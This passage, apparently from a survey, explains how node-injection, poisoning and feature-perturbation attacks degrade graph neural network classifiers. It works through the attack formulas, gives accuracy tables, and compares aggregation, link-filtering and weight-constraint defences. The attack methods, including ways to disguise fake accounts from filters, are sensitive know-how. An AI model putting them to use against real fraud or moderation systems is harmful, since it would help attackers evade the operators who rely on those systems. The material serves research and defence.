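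The node-injection attack that Sun and colleagues published in 2019, called NIPA, adds fake nodes with false labels to the training graph. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work. Each step has three parts:

1. Pick one of the injected nodes.
2. Pick any other node, real or injected, and link the two.
3. Choose a label for the injected node.

A separate neural network guides each part by estimating the total reward each option will bring, including rewards from later steps. With 281 nodes injected into Cora-ML, each step has about 6 million possible combinations of two nodes and a label. Splitting the step reduces this to about 3,400 options scored by the three networks together.

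After each step, NIPA trains a simulated classifier on the poisoned graph and tests it on validation nodes. The reward is 1 if the classifier's error has risen and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues ignore the size of the change in error because accuracy hardly differs from one step to the next. Each injected node gets about as many links as an average real node has, and the attack ends when all these links have been added.

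The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph, with one injected node for every ten real ones:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| Random links and labels | 75.6% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| NIPA with random labels | 72.1% | 63.0% | 70.4% |
| NIPA | 69.8% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Random links and labels accounted for about 10 of the 16 points lost on Cora-ML. Choosing the labels well added only one or two points to the loss on each graph.

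Random labels do so much harm partly because there are so many of them. Only 10% of the real nodes were in the training set, so at this budget the attacker supplied as many training labels as the operator had. With one injected node for every hundred real ones, NIPA still lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 79.0%. But an attacker could not add false labels if the operator trained only on labels from its own moderators.

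The injected nodes were present only during training, so they could not send messages or change any node's degree when the GCN made its predictions. All the harm came through the weights, and a target's distance from the injected nodes did not limit it.

*GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) later showed that injected nodes can do harm in training without adding labels. Its fake nodes are also less conspicuous than NIPA's. NIPA gives each fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, which can outweigh the average where most features are zero. GANI instead uses the features most common in a chosen class. It searches for the links that cause the most errors in a surrogate model with fixed weights, so the search doesn't account for retraining. Even so, with one injected node for every twenty real ones, the accuracy of a retrained GCN fell from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora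 and from 72.9% to 70.3% on Citeseer.

GANI lowered accuracy more than a version of the meta-gradient attack adapted to injection, which reduced accuracy on Cora only to 81.0%. However, GANI's injected nodes stay in the graph when the model predicts, so these figures combine the effects of changed messages and changed weights.

Changes designed to fool a fixed model can even make a retrained one more accurate. When Fang and colleagues used G-NIA, an evasion attack, to poison Pubmed, the GCN's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.1%.

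### Predicting the effect without retraining

Retraining a model for every possible change is expensive even on graphs of moderate size, as *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) points out. An influence function estimates the result from the model that is already trained. In its classic form, it predicts how the weights would change if the operator removed one training example z:

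new weights − old weights ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇_θ loss( z )

N is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇_θ loss(z) shows how strongly z was pulling on the weights, and the Hessian H describes the curvature of the total loss. Removing z moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

Removing an example from the loss leaves its node in the graph, still sending messages to its neighbours. *JuryGCN* (Kang, Zhou and Tong, 2022), for example, uses the formula to estimate what a GCN would learn without one node's label.

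Changing a link affects the messages as well as the weights. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, estimate both effects and add them together:

change in f ≈ parameter shift + change in message propagation

Here f is any quantity calculated from the model's outputs. In the threshold example, let f be q's mean minus the threshold. Adding the fake account raises q's mean by 1 and the threshold by 0.5, so f rises by 0.5. Earlier influence functions for graphs counted only the parameter shift, which in this example is the change in the threshold, so they would give a fall of 0.5.

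For a link between nodes u and v, the two parts are:

parameter shift = (1/N) · (∇_θ f)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · Σ [ ∇_θ loss_i( old graph ) − ∇_θ loss_i( new graph ) ]

change in message propagation = ± ( ∂f/∂A_uv + ∂f/∂A_vu )

The sum covers the labelled nodes i, and C is an approximation to the Hessian that is always invertible. The difference between the two gradients is the link's effect on the gradient. C⁻¹ converts this difference into a change in the weights, and ∇_θ f converts that into a change in f. If the link is outside the receptive field of every labelled node, the two gradients are equal and the parameter shift is zero.

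The formula for message propagation uses a plus sign for an insertion and a minus sign for a deletion. This part is a gradient estimate, so it has the usual error when a whole link is added or removed.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula with a four-layer GCN on the Cora graph. They compared the predicted and actual effects of single edge edits on three quantities: the loss on validation nodes, how much linked nodes' final numbers differ, and how much the model's outputs depend on nodes four hops away. The parameter shift and the change in message propagation were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so leaving either out causes a large error.

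The correlation between predicted and actual effects was as high as 0.95, and the predictions were accurate for both insertions and deletions. The correlation stayed above 0.8 in tests on other graphs and two other kinds of model. For GIF, an earlier method that counts only the parameter shift, the correlations were 0.09 for dependence on distant nodes and 0.14 for variation between neighbours.

However, the "actual" effects in the tests of the new method don't come from full retraining. They come from fine-tuning the trained weights θ_s to minimise an objective of Heo and colleagues' own:

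(1/N) · Σ D( new outputs, old outputs ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖² + (1/N) · Σ [ loss_i( new graph ) − loss_i( old graph ) ]

D measures how far the outputs for the labelled nodes have moved, and λ sets how strongly the objective holds the weights near their old values. The last sum rewards weights that fit the new graph better than the old one. The influence function approximates the result of minimising this same objective, so the high correlations show that the approximation is good, but not that the influence function predicts what an operator would get by retraining from scratch.

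For GIF, Heo and colleagues did retrain the model on the ordinary loss, starting from the original model's initial weights. They therefore judged the two methods against different targets, and part of the gap in the correlations may come from the new method having an easier target.

Avoiding full retraining as the target makes sense because a neural network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights and on when training stops. These can affect the final weights more than a single link does. Measuring the effect of one link under full retraining would probably require averaging over many runs.

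In one of their experiments, they used the formula to choose a set of edits that should lower the validation loss, then trained a GCN on the edited graph. Test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, from 69.3% to 69.6% on Citeseer and from 75.6% to 76.4% on Pubmed. Edits chosen with GIF made almost no difference. The gains are small, but they suggest that the formula's predictions carry over to real training, at least on average across many edits.

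The predictions get worse as the number of simultaneous edits grows, because the formula assumes the weights change only a little. With 100 links inserted into Cora at once, the correlation for validation loss was still 0.84. Heo and colleagues say the method is hard to scale to deep models.

The three quantities in these tests are totals or averages over many nodes, but an attacker or defender would usually want to know which individual predictions will flip. A prediction with a narrow margin could flip even if the validation loss hardly changed.

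Heo and colleagues edited only links between existing nodes. In principle, the formula could cover an unlabelled injected node by treating it as already in the graph with no links, then inserting all its links at once. A labelled node would also need a term for its own loss.

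## How attackers choose what to add

An attacker who can't test every option has to choose a new node's links and features before knowing how they will affect the model's predictions. Some published attacks use a simpler model to plan the changes. Others rank nodes by how far a change would spread from them. One solves a special case exactly, and the most recent ones try changes on the real model and learn from its outputs.

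### Dropping the activation function

Nettack, the 2018 attack that edits existing links and features, plans its changes on a two-layer GCN without the activation function. The attacker trains this surrogate on whatever labels are available. It scores each class c at the target t as follows:

score of c at t = Σ (Â²)_tu · (x_u · w_c) over all nodes u

Here x_u is node u's list of features, w_c is the list of learned weights for class c, and (Â²)_tu is the total weight of the two-step paths between u and t. Suppose the attacker switches on feature j at node u. The margin between the predicted class c and the runner-up r then changes by exactly:

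(Â²)_tu · (w_jc − w_jr)

If the paths have a total weight of 0.1 and the word's weight for r is 3 higher than its weight for c, switching the word on lowers the margin by 0.3. A second word with the same weights lowers the margin by another 0.3, because effects add up in a linear model. The attacker can therefore rank all the words without testing combinations.

Links are harder to score because a new link changes two degrees and therefore many entries of Â². Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates those entries without squaring Â again. Nettack uses this formula to score every candidate link before each greedy step.

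The surrogate does not capture any effect of the activation function, such as the sign change that made the second injected node in the three-node example nearly twice as harmful as the first.

Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks, which change the target's own links and features, succeeded far more often than indirect ones, which can only change other nodes. In the linear formula, a change to another node's features is multiplied by a path weight, which is usually small, before it reaches the target. A new link at the target adds a path and also lowers the weights on the old ones. Linking an injected node to the target gives the attacker much of this advantage without access to the target's account.

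### Choosing the links first

TDGIA, the injection attack by Zou and colleagues, splits the problem in two. It chooses the links first, when it doesn't yet know what messages the new nodes will send, so it looks for targets where any message would carry a high weight. Its score for a target v is:

λ(v) = 0.9/√(d(v)·b) + 0.1/d(v)

d(v) is the target's degree, and b is the largest number of links an injected node may have. The first term is modeled on GCN weights and the second on a mean. With b set to 100, a target of degree 4 scores 0.07 and one of degree 100 scores 0.01. TDGIA multiplies this score by a factor that rises from 0.67 to 1 with a surrogate's confidence in its prediction for v. This makes later links less likely to go to targets whose predictions earlier links have already flipped.

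With the links in place, TDGIA adjusts the new nodes' features by following gradients in the surrogate. For each target, it tries to reduce:

max(4 + ln p, 0)²

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the class it originally predicted. This reaches zero when p falls to about 1.8%, so the program stops working on targets it has clearly flipped and concentrates on the rest. A plain ln p would do the opposite, because its slope is 1/p and grows without limit as p approaches zero. TDGIA injects a fifth of its nodes at a time and repeats both steps for each batch.

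Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on the KDD Cup graph, which has about 660,000 papers, 50,000 of them targets. They injected 500 nodes and limited each to 88 links, because many of the competition's defences filtered out nodes with close to 100. Against the 12 best defences, TDGIA lowered the weighted average accuracy, which gives most weight to the defences that stayed most accurate, from 68.6% to 60.5%. The competition's most damaging attack lowered it to 64.9%, and AFGSM, an earlier injection attack that linearises the model as Nettack does, lowered it to 64.7%.

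The loss was little more than half as large when the links were spread evenly or at random instead of being chosen by the rule.

However, λ measures only how much weight a message would get in a single layer. It doesn't show whether the message would help or harm, or account for what happens in later layers. TDGIA can work without this information because it links its nodes directly to the targets and then tunes their features. Zou and colleagues leave the use of more distant neighbours to future work.

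### Treating the effect as diffusion

In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Ma, Ding and Mei (not the team behind GRAPHTEXTACK) studied an attacker who sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions. The attacker can change the features of 1% of the existing nodes, but not the most connected ones. These limits are meant to represent someone who controls a few ordinary accounts on a social network but can't hack a celebrity's.

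Such an attacker still knows the links, and these largely determine how influence spreads. Xu and colleagues had shown that one node's expected share of the influence on another equals the chance that a random walk from the second ends at the first. Ma and colleagues add up these chances over all starting points:

I(i) = Σ (M^L)_ji over all nodes j

M holds the probabilities of a single step, and M^L holds those after L steps. In the four-node path t–a–b–c with L = 2, a and b score 1.19 and the two end nodes score 0.81. A change at a should therefore have about 1.5 times as much effect on the whole graph as the same change at t. Like Takahashi's path score, this score uses only the links.

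They proved that the expected increase in the model's loss is proportional to this score, at least for small changes. The proof assumes that each path through the network is open with the same probability, as Xu and colleagues did, and that every node has the same chance of belonging to a given class.

As predicted, changing the highest-scoring nodes on Citeseer raised a GCN's loss almost in proportion to the size of the change. But accuracy soon stopped falling, because the loss keeps rising after a prediction has flipped and high-scoring nodes often influence the same targets. If two accounts share ten friends and changing either account would flip the predictions for all ten, changing both raises the loss further but flips no additional predictions.

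Ma and colleagues therefore adjusted the selection to avoid overlap. For each target, they list the 30 nodes with the most influence on it. They choose the node that appears on the most lists, remove those lists, rule out the node's direct neighbours, and repeat.

They justify this greedy procedure by proving that, under certain conditions, changing more nodes brings roughly diminishing returns in flipped predictions. One condition is that changing another node never restores a flipped prediction. This is plausible here because the attacker adds the same list of numbers to every chosen node's features. In a linear model, these additions all push a target's scores in the same direction, so changing more nodes can't undo a flip. The condition would be much less safe to assume for edge edits, whose effects can cancel.

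The table shows accuracy after attacks on a two-layer GCN and on a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which combines the outputs of all its layers. The attacker could not touch the 10% of nodes with the most links.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, 7 layers | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Random choice | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% |
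| Number of links | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Random-walk score | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% |
| Adjusted score | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

The original score did no better than random choice on the deeper model, and picking the nodes with the most links beat it in every case. Adjusting the score to avoid overlap made it the most harmful method in three of the four columns, by a wide margin on the deeper model.

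Only the choice of nodes is black-box in these experiments. Ma and colleagues chose which features to change by averaging the real model's gradients over all nodes, which their attacker could not have done. They treat this as a stand-in for expert knowledge, such as knowing which words suggest which topic.

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the limits on which nodes the attacker may change but tailored the new features to each node. Like Nettack, it uses a linear surrogate, so finding the best features for flipping one target's prediction becomes a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. This one is simple enough to solve by sorting.

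Suppose a target is classified as genuine with a margin of 0.5, and the paths from the attacker's account to it have a total weight of 0.1. The attacker may change two of the account's four features:

| Feature | Current value | Weight towards "fraudulent" | Best change | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Switch on | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | Switch off | −0.4 |
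| 4 | 0 | 1 | Switch on | −0.1 |

Changing features 1 and 3 lowers the margin by 0.7, so the prediction flips. GAIM repeats this for every target near a candidate node and counts how many it could push into the same wrong class. It then gives the candidate the feature changes most common among the solutions. It doesn't count the same target for two candidates.

Requiring all targets to be pushed towards the same wrong class helps the attack, because a word that pushes one target towards "fraudulent" may make it harder to push another towards a third class. Dropping this requirement made the attack about 4 points weaker on average, and using the same feature changes for every node made it about 7 points weaker.

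Yang and colleagues changed 1% of the nodes and at most 2% of each node's features. A two-layer GCN then had the following accuracy:

| Nodes chosen by | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 74.9% | 85.0% |
| Random choice | 82.6% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Number of links | 80.0% | 65.8% | 74.3% |
| Adjusted random-walk score | 83.1% | 65.8% | 82.1% |
| GAIM | 67.6% | 57.1% | 61.1% |

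GAIM lowered accuracy the most on all three graphs, except against an attention model on Cora, where the older adjusted random-walk score lowered it to 54.4% and GAIM to 61.2%.

The two studies got different results for the adjusted score. Ma and colleagues found it clearly better than random choice against a GCN on Cora and Pubmed, but Yang and colleagues found it slightly worse than random. One difference is that the later study took the feature changes from the gradients of 20 substitute models instead of the real model. Whatever the cause, a ranking based on links alone doesn't reliably find the most harmful nodes.

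Neither attack adds a node. An attacker could provisionally attach a new node and score it in the enlarged graph, but these scores, like the influence score, would leave out the changed weights and new paths.

### An exact solution for a linear model

Kohli and Sikdar built their attack, PEA, on those new paths. In a two-layer linear model whose old weights stay fixed, injected nodes with no features change the old nodes' outputs by S_v S_vᵀ X Θ, where S_v holds the weights on the new links. PEA looks for the links that make this change as large as possible:

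maximise ‖S_v S_vᵀ H‖² subject to ‖S_v‖² ≤ Δ²

H stands for XΘ, which holds the class scores each node would have without any messages. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, and Δ² is the budget. Kohli and Sikdar prove that the best choice is:

S_v = Δ · u₁ vᵀ

u₁ is the leading eigenvector of H Hᵀ, a table that compares the class scores of every pair of nodes. It gives each old node one number, which reflects how strongly that node follows the most prominent pattern in the scores. v holds one number per injected node and can be any list whose squares add up to one. Because v cancels out of S_v S_vᵀ, a single injected node has the same effect as a hundred that share the same budget.

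With these links, the change in the outputs is Δ² u₁ (u₁ᵀ H). Every old node receives the same list of class scores, u₁ᵀ H, multiplied by its own entry in u₁ and by the budget.

The theorem maximises the size of the change in the outputs, which is not the same as the number of predictions that flip. On the four-node path with features 1, 1, −1 and −1 and sum aggregation, the outputs are 3, 2, −2 and −3. With a budget of 1, the largest change comes from links with weights of 0.5 to t and a, and −0.5 to b and c. The outputs become 4, 3, −3 and −4, so no prediction flips and every output is further from zero than before. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that the attack fails whenever the change does not alter the order of the classes.

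An outsider doesn't know H, because it depends on the model's weights. PEA uses the model's final output, Z, instead and computes the leading eigenvector of Z Zᵀ. This takes one query and no gradients, but the query has to return the class scores of every node. The theorem doesn't cover this substitution, but in tests the resulting changes were about as large as those calculated from H.

PEA also sets negative link weights to zero, since an operator could easily reject them. The remaining links push every node they reach in the same direction, and a strong enough push puts all of these nodes in one class. This seems to explain the 59-point drop in accuracy on Cora when the attacker could write directly into S. The drop was no greater with 270 injected nodes than with 2. The final accuracy of 27.7% and the F1 score (an average over the classes) match those of a model that puts every paper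 in the same class.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when it calculates its own weights and the attacker injects one node for every twenty real ones.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear GCN | 41.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| GCN | 39.0 | 10.1 | 30.8 |
| GIN | 50.3 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The theorem covers only the linear model, but the attack did similar harm to an ordinary GCN and usually more to GIN, which sums messages without diluting the new ones.

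The eigenvector contributed little to PEA's effect. Against the linear GCN on Cora, 135 injected nodes lowered accuracy by 42 points with PEA and by 33 points when their links had random fractional weights instead. With 270 nodes, the losses were 59 points with PEA and 56 with random weights. At 135 nodes, random weights also did more harm than any of the four established injection attacks in the comparison, the best of which lowered accuracy by 28 points. With only 27 nodes, however, PEA lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while the best established attack lowered it by 2.2.

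Most of the advantage seems to come from allowing links with fractional weights. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights, so ten ordinary links of weight 1 use 10 units of it. An attacker can instead create 1,000 links of weight 0.1, because 1,000 × 0.1² is also 10. Those links have a total weight of 100 instead of 10 and reach a hundred times as many nodes.

Kohli and Sikdar also created a version for ordinary links, PEA-D, which keeps the strongest links and gives each a weight of 1. They leave improving it to future work. They tested it only on tasks that predict a number for a whole graph, such as a property of a molecule, so there is no evidence yet that the eigenvector helps an attacker change the predicted classes of nodes when the attacker has to use ordinary links.

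They propose checking the input. Many standard implementations accept any table of links, and one that accepted only 0s and 1s would block PEA outright. They also tested a filter that deletes links between nodes with few features in common. With 135 nodes injected into Cora, a strict setting reduced the drop in accuracy to 0.4 points, but the filter also deleted real links and lowered accuracy without an attack from 86.9% to 83.5%.

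Some models need fractional weights, so their operators can't ban them. Traffic forecasting models, for example, often use weights to represent the distances between sensors. PEA raised the average error of these models too, but weights based on each sensor's number of links usually raised it more.

### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can query the real model doesn't have to predict the effect of a change at all. NIPA used reinforcement learning in this spirit to poison a training graph, and G2A2C (2023) applies it to evasion. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, describe its predecessor, GA2C, which uses three neural networks:

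1. The first reads the target's neighbourhood and produces features for the new node.
2. The second chooses the new node's links one at a time.
3. The third estimates the total reward still to come.

After adding each link, the program queries the model. The reward is the rise in the loss for the model's original prediction, plus a bonus if the prediction changes. If a choice leads to more reward than the third network estimated, training makes similar choices more likely.

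GA2C computes its reward by running the real model on the altered graph, so the reward reflects the new message, the changed weights, the new paths and the activation functions. The number of options is again a difficulty, and most links would put the new node too far from the target to affect it. GA2C therefore favours links to the target's direct neighbours.

TIRBA, which Lan and Yuan published in July 2026, narrows the search further. It targets the class the model ranks second and steers the new node's features towards the average features of nodes in that class. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component. TIRBA also chooses features and links together, whereas GA2C generates the features first.

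In the main tests, the attacker could inject one node with one link for each target. The table shows how often a GCN misclassified the targets. PGD is a gradient-based attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| TDGIA | 28.6% | 41.2% | 25.8% | 70.0% |
| G2A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
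| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

TIRBA was also the most effective attack against the three other models Lan and Yuan tested. But on Pubmed, even a random node raised the error rate by 39 points. They don't explain this, but the reason may be that Pubmed's features are mostly small fractions, so a new node with values near 1 sends an unusually strong message.

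TIRBA always connects its first link to the target and uses its network for choosing links only if the budget allows more. With a budget of one link, it chooses only the added node's features. These results therefore show how much harm a well-designed direct neighbour can do, but they are little evidence about whether an attacker can foresee or exploit effects further away. The one-link budget also puts TDGIA at a disadvantage, because its main strength is choosing where to attach nodes.

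TIRBA's features may also be unrealistic. Features in citation networks are usually 0 or 1, and GA2C rounds its injected features to match. TIRBA's formula produces fractions between 0 and 1, and a penalty discourages their total from exceeding the budget. If the attack used those fractions without rounding them, some of its injected nodes would have features that no real paper could have.

An attack's success rate also looks higher when measured with one injected node per target than when measured across a whole graph. On Cora, TIRBA flipped about 44 more targets in every hundred. At that rate, 27 injected nodes would flip about 12 of the graph's 2,708 papers. TIRBA's result therefore doesn't conflict with the tests by Kohli and Sikdar, where all the targets shared 27 injected nodes, and G2A2C and the best established attack each lowered accuracy on Cora by only about 2 points.

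### Knowledge, cost and transfer

These attacks call for very different access, and the ones that know least about the model often assume unusual freedom elsewhere.

| Attack | What it changes | What the attacker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Existing links and features | The graph and some labels | Training a surrogate and scoring every candidate |
| TDGIA | Injected nodes | The graph and the training labels | 2,000 rounds of optimisation per batch of nodes |
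| Random-walk scores | Features of existing nodes | The graph and a rough idea of which features matter | Multiplying a table with a row and column for every node |
| GAIM | Features of existing nodes | The graph and some labels | Training a surrogate and sorting features for each nearby target |
| PEA | Fractional links from injected nodes | Every node's class scores | One query and one eigenvector |
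| G2A2C and TIRBA | Injected nodes | The graph and repeated access to confidence scores | Many queries and training three networks |

An attack planned on a surrogate is useful only if it transfers to the real model. Zou and colleagues ran TDGIA with seven surrogates against the same 12 KDD Cup defences. The attack did the most harm with a GCN as the surrogate, causing a loss of 8.1 points, and the least with GraphSAGE, causing a loss of 4.9. Both losses were larger than the 3.7 points caused by the best attack in the competition. Zou and colleagues suggest that a GCN works well because most later models build on it.

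GAIM's feature changes also transferred well. They were planned on a linear model, and on Cora they lowered a GCN's accuracy by 19 points and an attention model's by 24, although the attention model differs more from the linear one. But the attention model was also easier to disturb, since changing random nodes lowered its accuracy by 13 points.

An attack that works against an ordinary GCN is much harder to transfer to a defended model. The leading KDD Cup attacks cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68% to below 35%, but lowered the weighted accuracy of the 12 defended models by less than 4 points.

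Attacks that query the real model avoid the transfer problem, but they are slow, and the operator can see and limit the queries. Kohli and Sikdar repeated most of their tests ten times but ran G2A2C only five times, or three on Pubmed, because it took so long. Lan and Yuan don't report how many queries TIRBA makes. Both attacks also learn from small changes in the model's confidence, so a service that returned only the predicted class would remove most of the information they rely on.

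## Defences that weaken or remove suspicious messages

An operator who can't keep fake accounts out of a graph can still limit the effect of their messages. Some defences change how a node combines the messages it receives. Others remove suspicious links, or train the weights so that later layers amplify a disturbance less. Many of these defences do well against standard attacks but lose much of their advantage when the attacker knows how they work.

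### Replacing the mean

Suppose an account combines four messages with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the mean and the median are both 2.5. If a fake account then sends a fifth message with value 100, the mean rises to 22, but the median rises only to 3. The median would still be 3 if the fifth value were a million.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, built this idea into message-passing models. Gradient-based training works poorly with an aggregation that simply picks out one value, so they designed a smooth version, the Soft Medoid. It is a weighted average in which each message x_i gets a weight proportional to:

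exp( −(1/T) · Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖ )

The sum is the total distance from x_i to all the other messages, so a message far from the rest gets almost no weight. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights fall. At very low temperatures the Soft Medoid picks the most central message, and at very high ones it becomes the ordinary mean. With the five values above, it gives:

| Centre | Fifth value is 10 | Fifth value is 100 |
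|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 22.00 |
| Median | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 10 | 2.92 | 2.61 |

With T = 10, a value of 100 does less harm than a value of 10, because 100 is so far from the other values that it gets no weight. The most harmful value is about 6.5, which moves the centre to 3.04. An attacker therefore does the most harm with a message that is only moderately unusual.

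Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the share of bad values needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean, a single bad value is enough. Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of 0.5, the highest possible, so the shift in its output stays bounded as long as fewer than half the messages are bad. They reported that it made a model about 3 times as robust to link changes on Cora-ML and 5.5 times as robust on Citeseer.

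This guarantee protects accounts with few friends least. An account with one friend combines two messages, including its own, so two fake friends are enough to remove the protection. In a GCN, the protection depends on the total weight of the fake messages rather than their number, which helps an attacker whose accounts have few links. If three fake accounts with no other links befriend an account that has three friends of degree 4, the fake messages have a total weight of 0.80, against 0.71 for the four genuine ones, including the account's own.

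The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. Suppose a fake account befriends all five friends of an account t, but not t itself. Each friend receives one fake message among several genuine ones. Although the fake message is in the minority, it raises the friend's median from 2.5 to 3. In the next layer, t combines the messages from its friends. All five are now 0.5 too high, so t's median also rises by 0.5, and a learned weight of 3 would increase that error to 1.5.

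The Soft Medoid is also slow for nodes with many neighbours because it compares every pair of messages. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced the Soft Median, which weights each message by its distance from the median of each feature. For 100 messages, this means computing 100 distances instead of 4,950. The breakdown point is still 0.5 for large neighbourhoods.

A median still gives ground as the number of fake messages grows. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, one fake message of 100 moves the median to 3, two move it to 3.5 and three move it to 4. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, argue that this accumulating bias explains why several of the best defences, including the Soft Median, fail under large attacks. Their own model, RUNG, multiplies the weight of each link by:

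max( 0, 1/y − 1/γ )

Here y is the distance between the two nodes' current numbers, after scaling for degree, and γ is a threshold the operator chooses. With γ = 2, a link between nodes 0.5 apart gets a factor of 1.5, and one between nodes 1 apart gets 0.5. At a distance of 2 or more the factor is zero, so further messages over such links add no bias.

### Removing links between unlike nodes

RUNG sets some weights to zero, which in effect deletes those links. Other defences delete links using a simpler test of similarity. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that they test similarity because attacks concentrate on links between dissimilar nodes. Such links also change an average the most.

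Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard are two well-known filters that Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later attacked, along with other defences, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with low similarity scores before the model runs. The score is the number of words two nodes share divided by the number that appear in either. If two papers have ten words each and share two of them, their score is 2/18, or 0.11. GNNGuard repeats a similar test in every layer, using the cosine similarity of the numbers that currently represent the nodes, which would start at 0.2 for the same two papers.

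Deleting a link in advance removes the fake node's message, the changed weights and the new paths. A robust centre removes only the unusual message and leaves the link in place, so the fake node can still pass on other nodes' messages.

However, many genuine links join dissimilar nodes. Kohli and Sikdar tried a strict similarity filter against their eigenvector attack, and it lowered accuracy by more than 3 points when there was no attack.

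Attackers responded by making injected nodes resemble their neighbours. Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 with HAO, an addition to existing injection attacks that preserves homophily. In principle, the disguise should weaken each message. In the four-node path, node a has a value of 1 and averages three values with a mean of 1/3. A fake neighbour with value −1 would lower that average by 0.333. If a filter removes any link between nodes whose values differ by more than 1, the attacker must use a value of at least 0, which lowers the average by at most 0.083. The attacker would therefore need more fake nodes to do the same harm in the first layer.

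Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, disguised their nodes in two ways. One part of the attack penalises features that are far from those of well-connected real nodes near the target. Another trains a separate network to tell altered graphs from real ones, and rewards the attack for producing graphs that this network accepts. They tested JANUS against GNNGuard and against FLAG, which trains a model on deliberately altered features. The table shows the percentage of nodes misclassified:

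| Attack | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Citeseer, FLAG | Products, GNNGuard | Products, FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 45.8 | 43.7 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 49.6 | 47.9 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| JANUS | 60.4 | 50.5 | 93.2 | 98.1 |

These attacks were very large. Zhang and colleagues injected 1,000 nodes into the 3,327-node Citeseer graph and 2,099 into a 10,494-node sample of Products. Adding HAO to TDGIA increased its damage against GNNGuard by about 4 points on Citeseer and 10 on Products.

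Zhang and colleagues conclude that disguise makes an attack stronger. On Citeseer, JANUS succeeded against an ordinary GCN on 66.9% of targets with its two disguises and 43.2% without them. But the disguises also steer the search towards realistic features, so the version without them may do worse because it searches badly. A fair test of how disguise affects an attack's strength would compare the best disguised attack with the best undisguised one. In the same experiment, switching from the GCN to GNNGuard lowered JANUS's success rate to 56.7%, so the filter still had some effect.

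Added nodes that are disguised to pass one filter may still be caught by another. On Products, a standard anomaly detector scored 0.90 at separating nodes made by TDGIA with HAO from real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.48 on nodes made by JANUS.

### Limiting how much each layer amplifies a change

A disguised message still passes through the learned weights, which can amplify its effect. If each of two layers can stretch a difference threefold, a small disturbance can grow ninefold before it reaches the output. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes GCORN, a GCN whose training pushes the weight tables towards being orthonormal. Multiplying two lists of numbers by the same square orthonormal table can't enlarge the difference between them, so such weights don't amplify a disturbance. The method targets attacks on node features.

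The weights at the start of training matter as well. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, proved that when an attacker changes a GCN's input features by at most ε, the expected worst-case change in the outputs is no more than:

ε · Π ( 2^t·‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1)·‖W*‖ ) · Σ ŵ_u

The product Π runs over the layers. W₀ is a layer's initial weight table, W* is the table that training converges towards, and t is the number of passes through the training data. The last sum is of the weights of the paths between nodes. Smaller initial weights lower the limit, and longer training raises it.

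The formula is useless for estimating size, because its factor of 2^t reaches about 10³⁰ in each layer after 100 passes. Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηL)^t can replace 2^t, where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If ηL is 0.01, the factor after 100 passes is 2.7. In their experiments, the choice of initial weights changed robustness by up to 50%.

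Neither approach controls the margin directly. Halving the weights in the last layer of a GCN halves every change in the scores, but it also halves every margin, so an attack flips the same predictions. Constraining the weights helps only if it shrinks the attacker's effect on the scores more than it shrinks the margins.

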